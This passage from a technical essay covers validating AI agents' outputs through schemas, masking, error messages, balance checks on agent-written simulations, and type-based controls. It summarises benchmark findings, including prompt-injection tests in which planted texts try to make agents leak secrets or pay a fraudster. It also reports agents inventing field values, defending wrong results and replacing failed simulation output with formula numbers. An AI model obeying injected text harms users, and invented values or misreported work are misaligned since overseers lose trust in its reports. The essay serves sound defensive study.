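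Two default settings also weaken many schemas. JSON Schema accepts fields that the schema doesn't mention, so if the agent misspells the optional field "end_date" as "end_dat", the record passes and the payments continue indefinitely. A payment schema should forbid extra fields. Many validators ignore the label "date" on a text field unless they are configured to check it, so "next Friday" may pass as a date.

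### Masking and retrying

A program can enforce a schema while the model is writing or after it has finished. During writing, the program masks every token that would break the schema, as Mündler and colleagues did with TypeScript's type rules. Suppose the model has reached the currency field and gives EUR a probability of 60 per cent, the symbol € 25 per cent, GBP 10 per cent and the word "euro" 5 per cent. If the schema allows only EUR and GBP, the program masks the other two and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.7. EUR rises to about 86 per cent and GBP to about 14 per cent.

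*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the effect of masking the tokens a schema forbids. If the model would write the correct answer with probability P without masking, and the permitted tokens at each step of that answer have total probabilities Z₁, Z₂ and so on, then masking changes the probability to P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …). No Z is greater than 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely. This holds only if the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer.

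The last condition can easily fail. If the tenant owes the rent in Swiss francs, the correct value is CHF, which the schema doesn't allow. A mask would force the model to choose euros, pounds or dollars, and the payment would go through in the wrong currency. Without the mask, the model could enter CHF, and the validator would reject the record, exposing the gap in the schema.

The alternative is to validate the finished record and return any errors to the model for another attempt. This works with any model and any rule, including the comparison of dates and the balance lookup. But each retry requires another call to the model and may fail again, an objection the vendor .txt raises in a case study on the JSON Schema website. If the provider offers masking, it is sensible to use it to enforce the form and then validate the finished record against all the rules.

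### Valid records with wrong values

Several recent benchmarks measure separately whether a record fits its schema and whether its values are correct. The largest comparison is by Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the resulting record with a reference answer. The sources were encyclopedia passages, text from scanned documents and transcripts of meetings. This table has three of the models on encyclopedia text, and the model with the most accurate values on each of the other sources:

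| Source and model | Records that fit the schema | Correct values | Records correct in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia text, GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Encyclopedia text, GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Encyclopedia text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Scanned documents, Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | under 1% |

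More than half of the records GPT-5.4 produced from encyclopedia text contained a value that didn't match the reference, but a schema check would have flagged about 1 in 3,300 of all its records. The check would therefore have caught at most about 1 in 1,700 of the faulty ones. In one typical error, participants in a meeting about a new product put the target market at 15 to 35 years old, and a model recorded "25 to 35".

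The table understates the models' accuracy because the scoring was strict. "United States" scored zero if the reference was "American", and so did a list of correct items in a different order. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. They work for a company whose model was among the 21, though it came only sixth.

Masking didn't make the values much more accurate. When Singh and colleagues had the provider enforce the schema on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points across the three models they tested. For GPT-5.4, the share of valid records fell from 86.9 to 80.8 per cent. Enforcement should guarantee validity, but some records may have reached the length limit before they were complete.

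A schema check is more useful when the schema is very large or the model very small. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF files, none of the frontier models produced a single valid record for a financial schema with 369 fields. In another subject area, 90 per cent of the output was valid but only 12.5 per cent passed the correctness test. *VAREX* (2026) found that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters fail mostly by producing output in the wrong form. Some copied the schema instead of filling it in. Their invalid output rose from 2 or 3 per cent to almost 70 per cent when the schema defined part of its structure once and referred back to it elsewhere. Writing each definition in full wherever it applies avoids this problem.

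### Whether stricter tool descriptions help

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, compared three ways of describing the same tools to an agent that had to diagnose software faults: ordinary prose, a schema, and a schema with detailed error messages. The schema cut the average number of invalid calls from 5.39 to 3.72, but the average number of valid calls that did not help with the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The detailed messages made no further difference, and the agent never completed a task.

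The model had only half a billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether schemas help a capable agent succeed. The rise in useless calls nearly equals the fall in calls that were invalid or failed when run, so the schema seems mainly to have turned malformed mistakes into well-formed ones. A dashboard that counted only invalid and failed calls could mislead by showing this as an improvement.

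How a schema divides work among tools can matter more than how strict it is. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote one set of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and tested eleven models on the same 2,748 tasks. Success rates ranged from 0 to 97 per cent depending on the schema. Merging all the tools in a subject area into one, with a field to select the operation, lowered the success rates of the nine open-weight models by a median of 19 percentage points. Splitting tools into smaller ones did little harm. When the merged tool also put its inputs inside a nested record, the success rate of every one of those nine models fell by between 19 and 73 points.

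Switching between equivalent schemas also affected newer closed models, changing the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna by 32 points. A bank would therefore probably do better to offer separate tools for single and monthly payments than one tool called "bank" with a dozen operations. But no design was best for every model, so two or three are worth trying on a small sample of real tasks.

### What an error message should contain

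The best controlled evidence on validation messages comes from a text adventure game. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models plan a short series of commands to win each of 50 games, with up to four attempts. When a command was invalid, the model received one of four messages:

| Message after an invalid command | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
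|---|---|---|
| The original error only | 28% | 16% |
| The position of the command and its text | 36% | 18% |
| Position, text and valid alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| Position, text and valid alternatives, as labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all the improvement came from listing the valid alternatives, and it made no real difference whether the list was in prose or JSON. Some of the gain may be specific to games, because a list of valid commands also shows the player which objects are in the room.

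In the payment example, a good error message is "currency: received EURO, expected EUR, GBP or USD" rather than just "invalid currency". Listing the valid values could be dangerous for the account field, because an agent may pick one just to get past the error and pay the wrong person. For fields like that, the tool should return an instruction to ask the user.

Error messages can also help agents correct simple mistakes when they operate a computer by clicking. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), a model put both screen coordinates into the field for x and left out y. After a message about the missing field, it gave a valid click and completed the task. Other agents recovered from a format error but still failed the task.

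General advice on how to recover is less reliable than specific information about the error. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) made tools fail on purpose while agents worked in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. In the main experiment, advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points in three comparisons with a neutral reminder. Revised advice did better on six further tasks, with 161 correct results out of 192, against 142 with neutral feedback. The improvement came from GPT-4o mini, an old model, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic already completed the recoverable cases. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested 13 open models and found that what a model does next can change even with where the same message appears in the conversation. This agrees with the Pyrefly team's experience with type errors.

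### The dispute over format and reasoning

The most contested question about schemas is whether they make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. But the effect depended on the task. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON on a medical classification test, and the paper suggests this was perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted answers.

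In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rejected the conclusion on behalf of .txt, which sells software for constrained output. Kurt mainly objected that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions differed in more than the constraint.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the loss of accuracy caused by asking a model to use a format from the loss caused by the mask that enforces it. It tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent with no format, 57.3 per cent when the prompt asked for one, and 55.7 per cent when a mask also enforced it, so nearly three-quarters of the loss came from the request. The models tended to write shorter answers when they had to use a format, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

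Nguyen and colleagues reached a compatible result by changing only the mask and keeping the prompt and output format the same. Masked output matched or beat unmasked output across their models. The largest gains, of up to 17.4 per cent, came from masks that also limited the length or range of the answer. For example, when a task was to join the last letters of four names, the mask allowed only four-letter answers. A payment tool could similarly limit the account field to people the tenant has paid before.

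One experiment seems to contradict this. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema with or without a mask, but 91.5 per cent were correct without the mask and only 48 per cent with it. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

A mask that permits the correct entries can't explain this, because by Nguyen and colleagues' formula it can't make those entries less likely, and the model was already writing them 91.5 per cent of the time. Either the prompts differed, or the mask ruled out the way the model normally wrote a correct entry, for instance by requiring a different field order or spacing. Masking software can do this without anyone noticing, so a team should compare accuracy with the mask on and off before relying on it.

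Newer commercial models lose little or no accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, requesting a format lowered GPT-5 nano's score by an average of 5.2 points, but three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did slightly better with a format than without. A JSON mask never lowered any of these three models' scores by more than 2 points on a test. Masks for less common formats were riskier. With an XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9 to about 30 per cent, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. The claim from 2024 is out of date for recent commercial models using JSON, but it still applies to many small open models.

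### Reasoning first and filling in the form second

The usual remedy is to let the model work out the answer in ordinary prose and only then fill in the form. The agent would first write that the rent is 850 euros a month, that the payments run from January to December, and that the landlord's account is the one in the lease. Then it would produce the record. There are several ways to arrange this:

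- Two calls to the model, one to answer the question and one to put the answer into the required format.
- A single call in which the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it answers.
- A single call in which the model writes freely until it produces a special token, which turns on the mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, proposed this method.
- A "reason" field in the form itself. It must come before the answer field, because a model writes in order and can't use reasoning it hasn't yet written.

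Lee and colleagues compared the first two methods with answering directly in the format. Two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. The scratchpad improved it in 43 but reduced it in 11. The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens, whereas switching on the mask partway through added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The second call can also introduce mistakes when it copies the answer, as Tam and colleagues saw with a small Llama model. The rules should therefore run on the final record, regardless of the prose before it.

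### Required fields and invented values

A required field can cause an error that no validator will detect. Suppose the payment form also requires a purpose, which must be rent, salary or goods, and a user asks only to send 850 euros to a certain account. The agent has no way to know the purpose but can't submit the form without one, so it may guess "rent".

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured this by giving thirteen models a social media post with 870 replies, none of which they could see, and asking what people were saying. Any specific answer was therefore an invention. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a form that required a real value:

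| Model | Invented an answer in prose | In a form with a way out | In a form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never invented an answer when it had a way to decline and always did when it had none. Haiku refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53, which kept their rates of invented answers low. Refusing is honest, but the software that receives the answer will treat it as a failure. The form made little difference for most of the open models, because they usually invented an answer in prose too.

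The type of field also matters. Usman gave GPT-5.5 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, the model invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". Making a schema stricter with a fixed list of options can therefore remove the only honest answer.

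Written instructions are a weak substitute for an option such as "unknown". Telling models not to guess the mood worked well when they answered in prose, but it had no effect on four of six models when the form required a value. Some instructions even require models to invent values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to fill a missing required field with the first permitted option if the schema has no default. In the payment form, this rule would label every payment of unknown purpose as "rent".

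Every required list should therefore include a value such as "unknown". According to *JSON Schema*, the documentation for the widely used validator Ajv, marking a field as "nullable" doesn't add an empty value to its list of options, so the developer must add it separately. Such values help only if the model uses them. In about 200 trials, five small open models never chose "insufficient evidence" for the fields that mattered, even though the mask permitted it.

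A model may also choose "unknown" too readily. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a prompt's wording, as well as real uncertainty, can make a model decline to answer. A test should therefore include cases where the source contains the answer. In Usman's test, the four commercial models filled in every field correctly once they had the call transcript.

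A payment with any detail marked "unknown" must not reach the bank. The tool can accept either a complete payment or a list of the missing facts, which the software can send back to the user as a question.

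## Checking results against conservation laws and balances

A schema mostly checks the values in a record one at a time, while a balance check tests whether several values are consistent with each other. A balance check can therefore catch a wrong number that has the right type, unit and form. It is useful for stock records, accounts and the physical simulations that agents now write, many of which run without errors but give wrong answers.

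### How to build the check

Suppose an agent writes a daily report on a tank of solvent. The tank held 100 kg in the morning, took in 300 kg and lost 180 kg, and the report says that 208 kg remains. The check has five steps:

1. Name the conserved quantity. Here it is the mass of the solvent. Volume would be a poor choice, because liquids expand as they warm up.
2. Draw a boundary. Here it is the wall of the tank.
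3. Add up the stock and the flows across the boundary: 100 + 300 − 180 = 220 kg.
4. Compute the residual, which is the difference between the expected and reported amounts: 220 − 208 = 12 kg.
5. Compare the residual with a tolerance, the largest difference that harmless inaccuracies could explain. If the agent rounded all four figures to the nearest kilogram, rounding explains at most 2 kg, so the report fails.

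The residual doesn't show where the mistake is. The agent may have misread a gauge or left out a delivery of 12 kg. Or the tank may be leaking, in which case every figure in the report is right but the list of flows is incomplete. A failed balance proves an error in the report only if the check counts everything that crosses the boundary or changes inside it. If a chemical reaction uses up solvent, for example, the sum needs a term for that.

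A balance check misses mistakes that leave the total unchanged. Suppose 120 kg of the outflow went to a paint plant and 60 kg to a glue plant, and the agent swaps the two destinations. The outflow is still 180 kg, so the report passes the check. A second balance around the paint plant would expose the swap, but only if the plant measured what it received.

Wrong physics code can also pass such checks. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on code that calculates how structures bend. One task is to compute a matrix that gives the forces on the ends of a beam for any movement of those ends. The matrix should be symmetric, and moving the whole beam without bending it should require no force. The benchmark includes a deliberately wrong version that swaps the beam's vertical and horizontal stiffness. This version still has both properties because it correctly describes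 a different beam. The tests catch the error by comparing the matrix entries with textbook formulas.

### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance should be based on the known sources of inaccuracy, not chosen to make the current result pass. If the tank's instruments are accurate to 1 per cent, their errors could add up to about 8 kg, so a residual of 12 kg still shows a mistake. If they are accurate to only 2 per cent, their errors could add up to nearly 16 kg, which is enough to explain the same residual without a mistake.

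Most simulations advance time in small steps, which is another source of inaccuracy. For example, the energy of a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should stay constant. Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate the motion, multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where Δt is the length of the step and ω is the frequency in radians per unit of time. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 10.5 per cent over 1,000 steps. With steps half as long, it grows by 5.1 per cent over the same period. A residual that shrinks with the step length is numerical error, which a better method will also reduce. If the residual stays at 10 per cent however short the steps are, the equations probably contain a mistake.

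Software defaults can make a tolerance looser than it looks. The symmetry test in *FEM-Bench* sets a tolerance of 10⁻¹², but the NumPy function it calls also allows a difference of one part in 100,000 by default. Some entries in the matrix are above a trillion, so two that should be equal could differ by more than 10 million and still pass.

A program should also check that its solver reached a good enough answer. Many solvers improve an approximate answer step by step and stop when it is good enough or when they reach a limit. *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (Conrads and Di Napoli, 2026) describes a physics program, written by people, in which one such procedure always failed to converge in a test. Nobody noticed, because a bug kept the number of steps from being passed to the rest of the program. The program had no consistency checks, and some nonsensical output also went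 unnoticed for a time. Conrads and Di Napoli urge other teams to add such checks, including tests of residuals.

When a quantity isn't conserved, a weaker rule may still hold. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), which tests models on simulations of 3D scenes, notes that a video can look smooth and still violate conservation laws. For fluids and soft objects, which lose energy as they move, it checks instead that energy never rises, that the scene settles, and that objects don't pass through one another.

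### Missing methane in a model of a reactor

In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) used balance checks on a simulation that agents wrote. A researcher with no experience in the field had GPT and Claude models simulate a reactor that grows graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, from methane. The researcher set a numerical test in advance for each of the six stages of the work. One required the simulation to conserve mass to within 1 per cent, and another required methane flows at the inlet and outlet to balance to within 0.3 per cent.

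Gas enters the reactor tube at 300 kelvins and heats to 1,273, so it expands and speeds up about fourfold. The amount of methane passing any point each second depends on the gas's density, its speed and its methane share. Both agents at some point used an equation that left out the density. This equation keeps speed times share constant, so where the gas moves four times as fast, the share must fall to about a quarter. In the simulation it fell to about 27 per cent of its initial value, which looked just like methane turning into graphene.

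Switching off the reaction exposes this error. With nothing using up methane, its share should be the same everywhere in the tube. The position of the boundary matters here too. In a simplified version of the problem without diffusion, a balance around the whole tube would pass, because the gas cools to 300 kelvins before it leaves, slows down again and regains its original share of methane. A balance around only the first half of the tube would reveal the loss.

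Other errors in the project could have passed any mass balance. GPT set the inlet speed to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the mistake remained through 13 further prompts. As much gas flowed out as flowed in, so mass still balanced. GPT may have calculated the speed for hot gas, since it was too high by the same factor as the rise in temperature. Errors in the surface chemistry, including a missing term, made the graphene grow about 200 times too fast. Mass can still balance at the wrong growth rate if the model removes as much carbon from the gas as it adds to the surface. The agent defended these results through three versions with plausible arguments about reaction speeds.

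### Balances that can't fail

Some balance checks are uninformative because the calculation guarantees that they pass. Many simulation programs divide space into cells and compute one flow for each face between two cells. They subtract that amount from one cell and add it to its neighbour, so the total mass in a closed container stays the same to within rounding error, even if the formula for the flow returns random numbers.

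*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports an agent's combustion model that conserved mass to within one part in a trillion. Its predictions of how long the fuel takes to ignite still differed from experimental data by an average of 6.3 per cent. An expert's model was off by 3.8 per cent, so the agent's work doesn't account for the whole difference, but the mass balance did not reveal any of it.

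The tank report has the same weakness if the agent calculated the remaining amount by subtraction. The check then repeats the agent's calculation, and someone has to weigh the tank to learn anything new. A balance can also close because the agent invented an entry to fill the gap.

The faulty methane equation conserves speed times share exactly, so a check that takes its totals from the same equation will pass. To catch the error, the check has to calculate the mass of methane independently, from density, speed and share.

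An easy way to test whether a check is empty is to put a realistic mistake into a correct program and see whether the residual changes. If no such mistake changes it, the check should use another quantity. In the simulation of the spring, checking the mass of the weight is pointless because it never changes, but checking the energy reveals a time step that is too long.

### Little's law

Balance checks also work on countable things, such as customers or parts in a factory. Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is their average arrival rate, and W is the average time an item spends there. If 30 customers an hour enter a café and each stays for half an hour, there are 15 customers in the café on average.

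The law follows from calculating the customers' total time inside in two ways. Suppose the café opens and closes empty, and N customers visit over T hours. They spend a total of N × W customer-hours inside. Multiplying the average number of people present by the opening time gives the same total, so L × T = N × W. N/T is the arrival rate λ, so dividing both sides by T gives L = λW.

A short simulation can seem to break Little's law. If the café opens empty and the simulation stops after an hour, the number of customers climbs from 0 to 15 in the first half hour and then stays there. The average over the hour is about 11, although λW is 15. The model is correct, but some customers are still inside when the simulation stops, so their stays are incomplete. A check based on the law therefore needs a long run or a correction for the incomplete stays.

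### Silent errors in simulated factories

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, tried such checks on 243 attempts by agents to build factory simulations. A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. The agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked from short written descriptions and built the models in SimuLean, an open-source simulator. One description specified four machines in a row, with room for three parts between each machine and the next.

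Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira built a reference model for each task, ran it and the agent's model 100 times each, and compared the results. To count as valid, the agent's model had to come within 5 per cent of the reference for output and for the share of time machines and workers were busy, and within 15 per cent for queue lengths and waiting times.

By this standard, 207 of the 243 attempts were valid, 6 ran out of tokens, and 30 were silent errors. In 216 of the attempts, the simulator also built each finished model and ran it briefly, to reject any that crashed or got stuck. This build-and-run check rejected none of them.

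Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on the models' behaviour. One tested that no items appeared or vanished, one tested Little's law, one tested that items reached the end of the line, and one tested that no worker was busy at a station that had stopped. Together the eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors:

| Silent error | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Counted an operator as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
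| Doubled a demand figure that was already doubled | 9 | 0 |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 | 1 |
| Added a priority rule that the task didn't mention | 2 | 0 |
| Handled a forklift differently from the description | 1 | 0 |

The result depends almost entirely on one check and one task. All 15 operator errors occurred on that task. Each time, the agent stopped the stations but not the operator for the break, so the simulator recorded the operator as busy 94 per cent of the time instead of 88. The check on busy workers caught all 15 errors without a false alarm, but it isn't a balance check, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira already knew about the failures when they wrote it. They therefore describe 16 of 30 as an upper bound.

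The sixteenth flag was accidental. The model used the wrong unit of time, but it failed the Little's law check because its run was too short. Short runs also caused most of the false alarms. Apart from that one flag, the other seven checks detected none of the agents' mistakes, and they raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models.

The check on vanishing items had little chance of finding anything, because SimuLean itself records each item as it enters and leaves a machine. It would be more useful on a simulation that an agent programs from scratch, where a mistake in the code could lose or duplicate an item.

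Little's law can't detect a consistent mistake in the unit of time. If an agent reads every minute as an hour, the arrival rate falls by a factor of 60 and each item stays 60 times as long, so λW, the average number of items in the system, is unchanged. Two models had this fault, and their output was one-sixtieth of the correct value. If each duration had carried a unit label, a checker could have compared the units.

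The doubled demand was partly the fault of the task description. According to it, demand had doubled, but the model the agents received already included the increase. The agents doubled it again in all nine attempts, and none asked what was meant. The resulting models were internally consistent but had twice the intended demand.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also put 45 defects into correct models, such as wrong routes, units or machine capacities. The gate caught 4, the eight checks caught 11, and comparison with the reference models caught 32. The checks caught no defect that both the gate and the comparison had missed. In normal use there is no reference model, though, so checks that catch 11 of 45 defects can still be worth running if they raise few false alarms.

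A clearer description can prevent some errors that checks would otherwise need to catch. Claude Opus 5.5 also programmed six of the tasks from scratch in Python, and all 18 attempts were valid. The instructions for the Python version defined "busy" as working on a part, which almost ruled out the mistake with the operator's break.

### Silent errors in scientific simulations

In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) explain that the same kind of mistake can be harmless, obvious or silent. A simulation of moving atoms advances in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. If a user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds and the agent uses 1, the simulation only takes longer. It crashes with steps of 10, but with steps of 3 it finishes and gives plausible but wrong results. When no heat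 enters or leaves the simulated material, checking total energy is a natural way to look for steps that are too long.

An energy check can't find a mistake that the agent makes after the simulation. In one of the team's tests, the agent had to write a script that measured how far lithium ions moved through a liquid. The basic version of the agent got only 1 per cent of the scripts right. Every faulty script used an option that wrongly subtracted the ions' own average movement from the result, so the measurement would be wrong even if the simulation was correct.

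The team also ran a complete calculation 30 times with a multi-agent system and 30 times with a single agent, both based largely on GPT-5. Silent errors affected 4 of the multi-agent runs and 12 of the single-agent runs, though Park and colleagues say that a better single agent may be possible. Their system also reports how many atoms of each kind are in every output structure, which makes missing atoms easy to notice.

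Agents often understand a method and still implement it wrongly. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers. The best agent, built on GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 per cent for understanding the methods but only 21 per cent for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any paper. These models are from early 2026 or before, so newer ones would probably do better.

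In one task, an agent simulated a very short pulse of light but left out a step that puts the data in the right order. The pulse appeared 500 femtoseconds too early, and the part of the output that mattered contained almost nothing. Comparing the energy in that part with the original pulse's energy should have exposed the error, but adding up the energy over all times would not have. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from an odd result to its cause, and rarely tested their code on cases with known answers. Some agents gave up on a failing simulation and filled the output file with numbers from a simple formula.

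The checks agents do run are often too weak. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, agents declared 18 runs finished without noticing a wrong setting or an export that had lost information. They had checked the number of rows and the shape of the files. Those checks can reveal missing data but not wrong values.

Yang's Judge Agent adds stronger checks to simulations that models write. Without it, 42 per cent of 134 test cases failed silently. Five checks before the simulation ran reduced the share to 6 per cent, and an audit of the results caught 6 of the remaining 8 failures, which reduced it to 1.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the checks before the run, which mainly apply standard numerical analysis, such as testing whether the problem has a unique solution and whether the time step is short enough. Conservation laws were only one part of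 the audit. Yang is the paper's only author and founded the company that develops the system, so the figures need independent confirmation.

### Comparing with the request or a second model

A model that is consistent but describes the wrong problem has to be compared with something outside itself, such as the request. Song and colleagues, who found that many simulation files described the wrong problem, built a program that extracts the equations, coefficients and boundary conditions from a file and compares them with a specification. They tested it on 1,313 versions of correct files in which they had changed the physics. The program flagged 1,286 of these and marked none of the other 27 as correct. It also accepted all 962 versions that they had rewritten without changing the physics.

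In a smaller set of simulations that the team ran, 56 of the 63 files in which the program found a violation gave results more than 1 per cent away from the reference solution, compared with 6 of the 48 files that passed every check. But the program needs a correct specification. When models wrote the specification themselves and misread the request, some of them changed correct code in response to the program's report.

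Another option is to build the simulation twice. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had agents recreate an expert's published simulation of a welding workshop. Three models that Claude Opus 5.5 programmed in Python agreed closely with one another but gave about 6 per cent more working days per unit than the published one. The difference led the researchers to a mistake in the published model, which used the wrong crane for one step. After they corrected that model, nine new models built by agents came within 0.4 per cent of its result. Each Python model took about a quarter of an hour and cost about 2 dollars, so a second model is cheap when the decision is important.

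The second model has to be based on an independent reading of the task, as well as having independent code. Comparing the nine attempts that doubled the demand twice with one another would not have revealed the error. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest asking the agent to list anything ambiguous in the request before it starts building, but they haven't tested this.

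## Using types to limit what an agent may do

Suppose the agent that pays the tenant's rent reads a fraudulent e-mail giving a new bank account for the landlord. A payment to that account will still fit its schema, because the fraudster's account number also has eight digits. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that a schema covers the names and types of fields, but not whether the source of a value had the authority to supply it.

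In this kind of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page, to change what the agent does. One defence is to include more information in a value's type, such as its source. If the payment tool accepts only an "account number from the signed lease", a number from an e-mail has the wrong type, however convincing the e-mail is. Types can also carry a permission or a secrecy label, so that a compiler can reject code that would misuse a file or reveal a secret.

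### Origins, permissions and secrecy

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives a simple example of a type that records where a value came from. In the paper's system, ELBA, an agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell. One agent puts together bibliographies. A library function fetches an entry from DBLP, a public database of computer science papers, and returns it with the type "trusted entry". No other function can produce a value of that type, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts nothing else. If the agent makes up a reference and tries to add it, the program doesn't compile, because the reference is ordinary text.

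On 100 tasks, this agent wrote 925 citations, and none had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with the same model and a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The type guarantees only that an entry came from DBLP, so the agent could still cite irrelevant papers.

Controlling actions and secrets takes three more ideas:

- A **capability** is a value that a program must hold before it can perform a certain action, and that it can't make for itself. A hotel key card works in a similar way. A program that holds a capability for the folder "reports" can write there, but it can't use it to open the folder "payroll".
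- A **pure function** computes a result from its inputs and does nothing else. Counting the words in a letter is pure. Counting them and then e-mailing the number to someone isn't.
- **Information flows** from one value to another if the first can influence the second. If an agent reads a salary and writes "above average" in a public report, information has flowed from the salary to the report, even though the figure doesn't appear there.

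A program can track information flow by labeling values with who may read them and who could have influenced them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the usual rules for combining labels. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. The summary's label also lists everyone who could have influenced either document, so one untrusted source is enough to make the summary untrusted.

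### How TACIT keeps a secret inside a wrapper

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which uses the Scala compiler to stop an agent from leaking secrets. With an experimental Scala feature, each function's type lists the capabilities the function uses. A pure function that turns text into text therefore has a different type from one that also writes to a file.

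TACIT treats the agent's model as untrusted, because it usually runs on another company's computers. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a secret contract:

1. The agent writes a short Scala program and submits it through a tool call.
2. The compiler checks the program in a "safe mode", which removes escape hatches such as forced conversions from one type to another.
3. If the program breaks the rules, it doesn't run. The agent receives the error message and can try again.
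4. If the program passes, it runs and reads the contract. The library returns the text inside a wrapper called Classified.
5. The program can process the text only by handing the wrapper a pure function. The result stays in a wrapper too.
6. To get a summary, the program passes the wrapped contract to a second, trusted model on the user's own computers. The summary also comes back in a wrapper.
7. When the program prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent sees only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)".

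The agent can compile a program that counts the words in the contract, although it never sees the number. If the program copies the contract to an ordinary file, the compiler rejects it, because a function that writes to a file isn't pure. The compiler does this whether the agent made an honest mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

Capabilities in TACIT also expire. A program that asks for access to a folder gets a capability that lasts for one marked block of code. The compiler rejects the block if it returns anything that still holds the capability. The library makes other checks while the program runs, such as whether a file is inside the permitted folder.

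### What the tests of TACIT found

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a folder of access keys and confidential documents. In 120 trials per model, the agent did a legitimate task while a planted text tried to make it reveal a secret. In 11 more, the user asked for secrets outright or pretended to have the authority to see them. The team ran every trial with and without the wrapper:

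| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, with the wrapper | 131 of 131 | 131 of 131 |
| Trials without a leak, no wrapper | 129 of 131 (98.5%) | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |
| Legitimate tasks completed, with the wrapper | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, no wrapper | 83.3% | 88.3% |

With Claude, the wrapper prevented only two leaks, a difference that could be due to chance. The better argument for TACIT is that the compiler applies the same rules whichever model writes the code, so the trials mainly test whether the implementation has security flaws. Members of the team had already helped produce computer-checked proofs that the underlying type system is sound, but they have yet to prove that safe mode as a whole provides the guarantees claimed for it.

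Claude completed fewer tasks without the wrapper, perhaps because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about a planted text and often ran out of time or turns.

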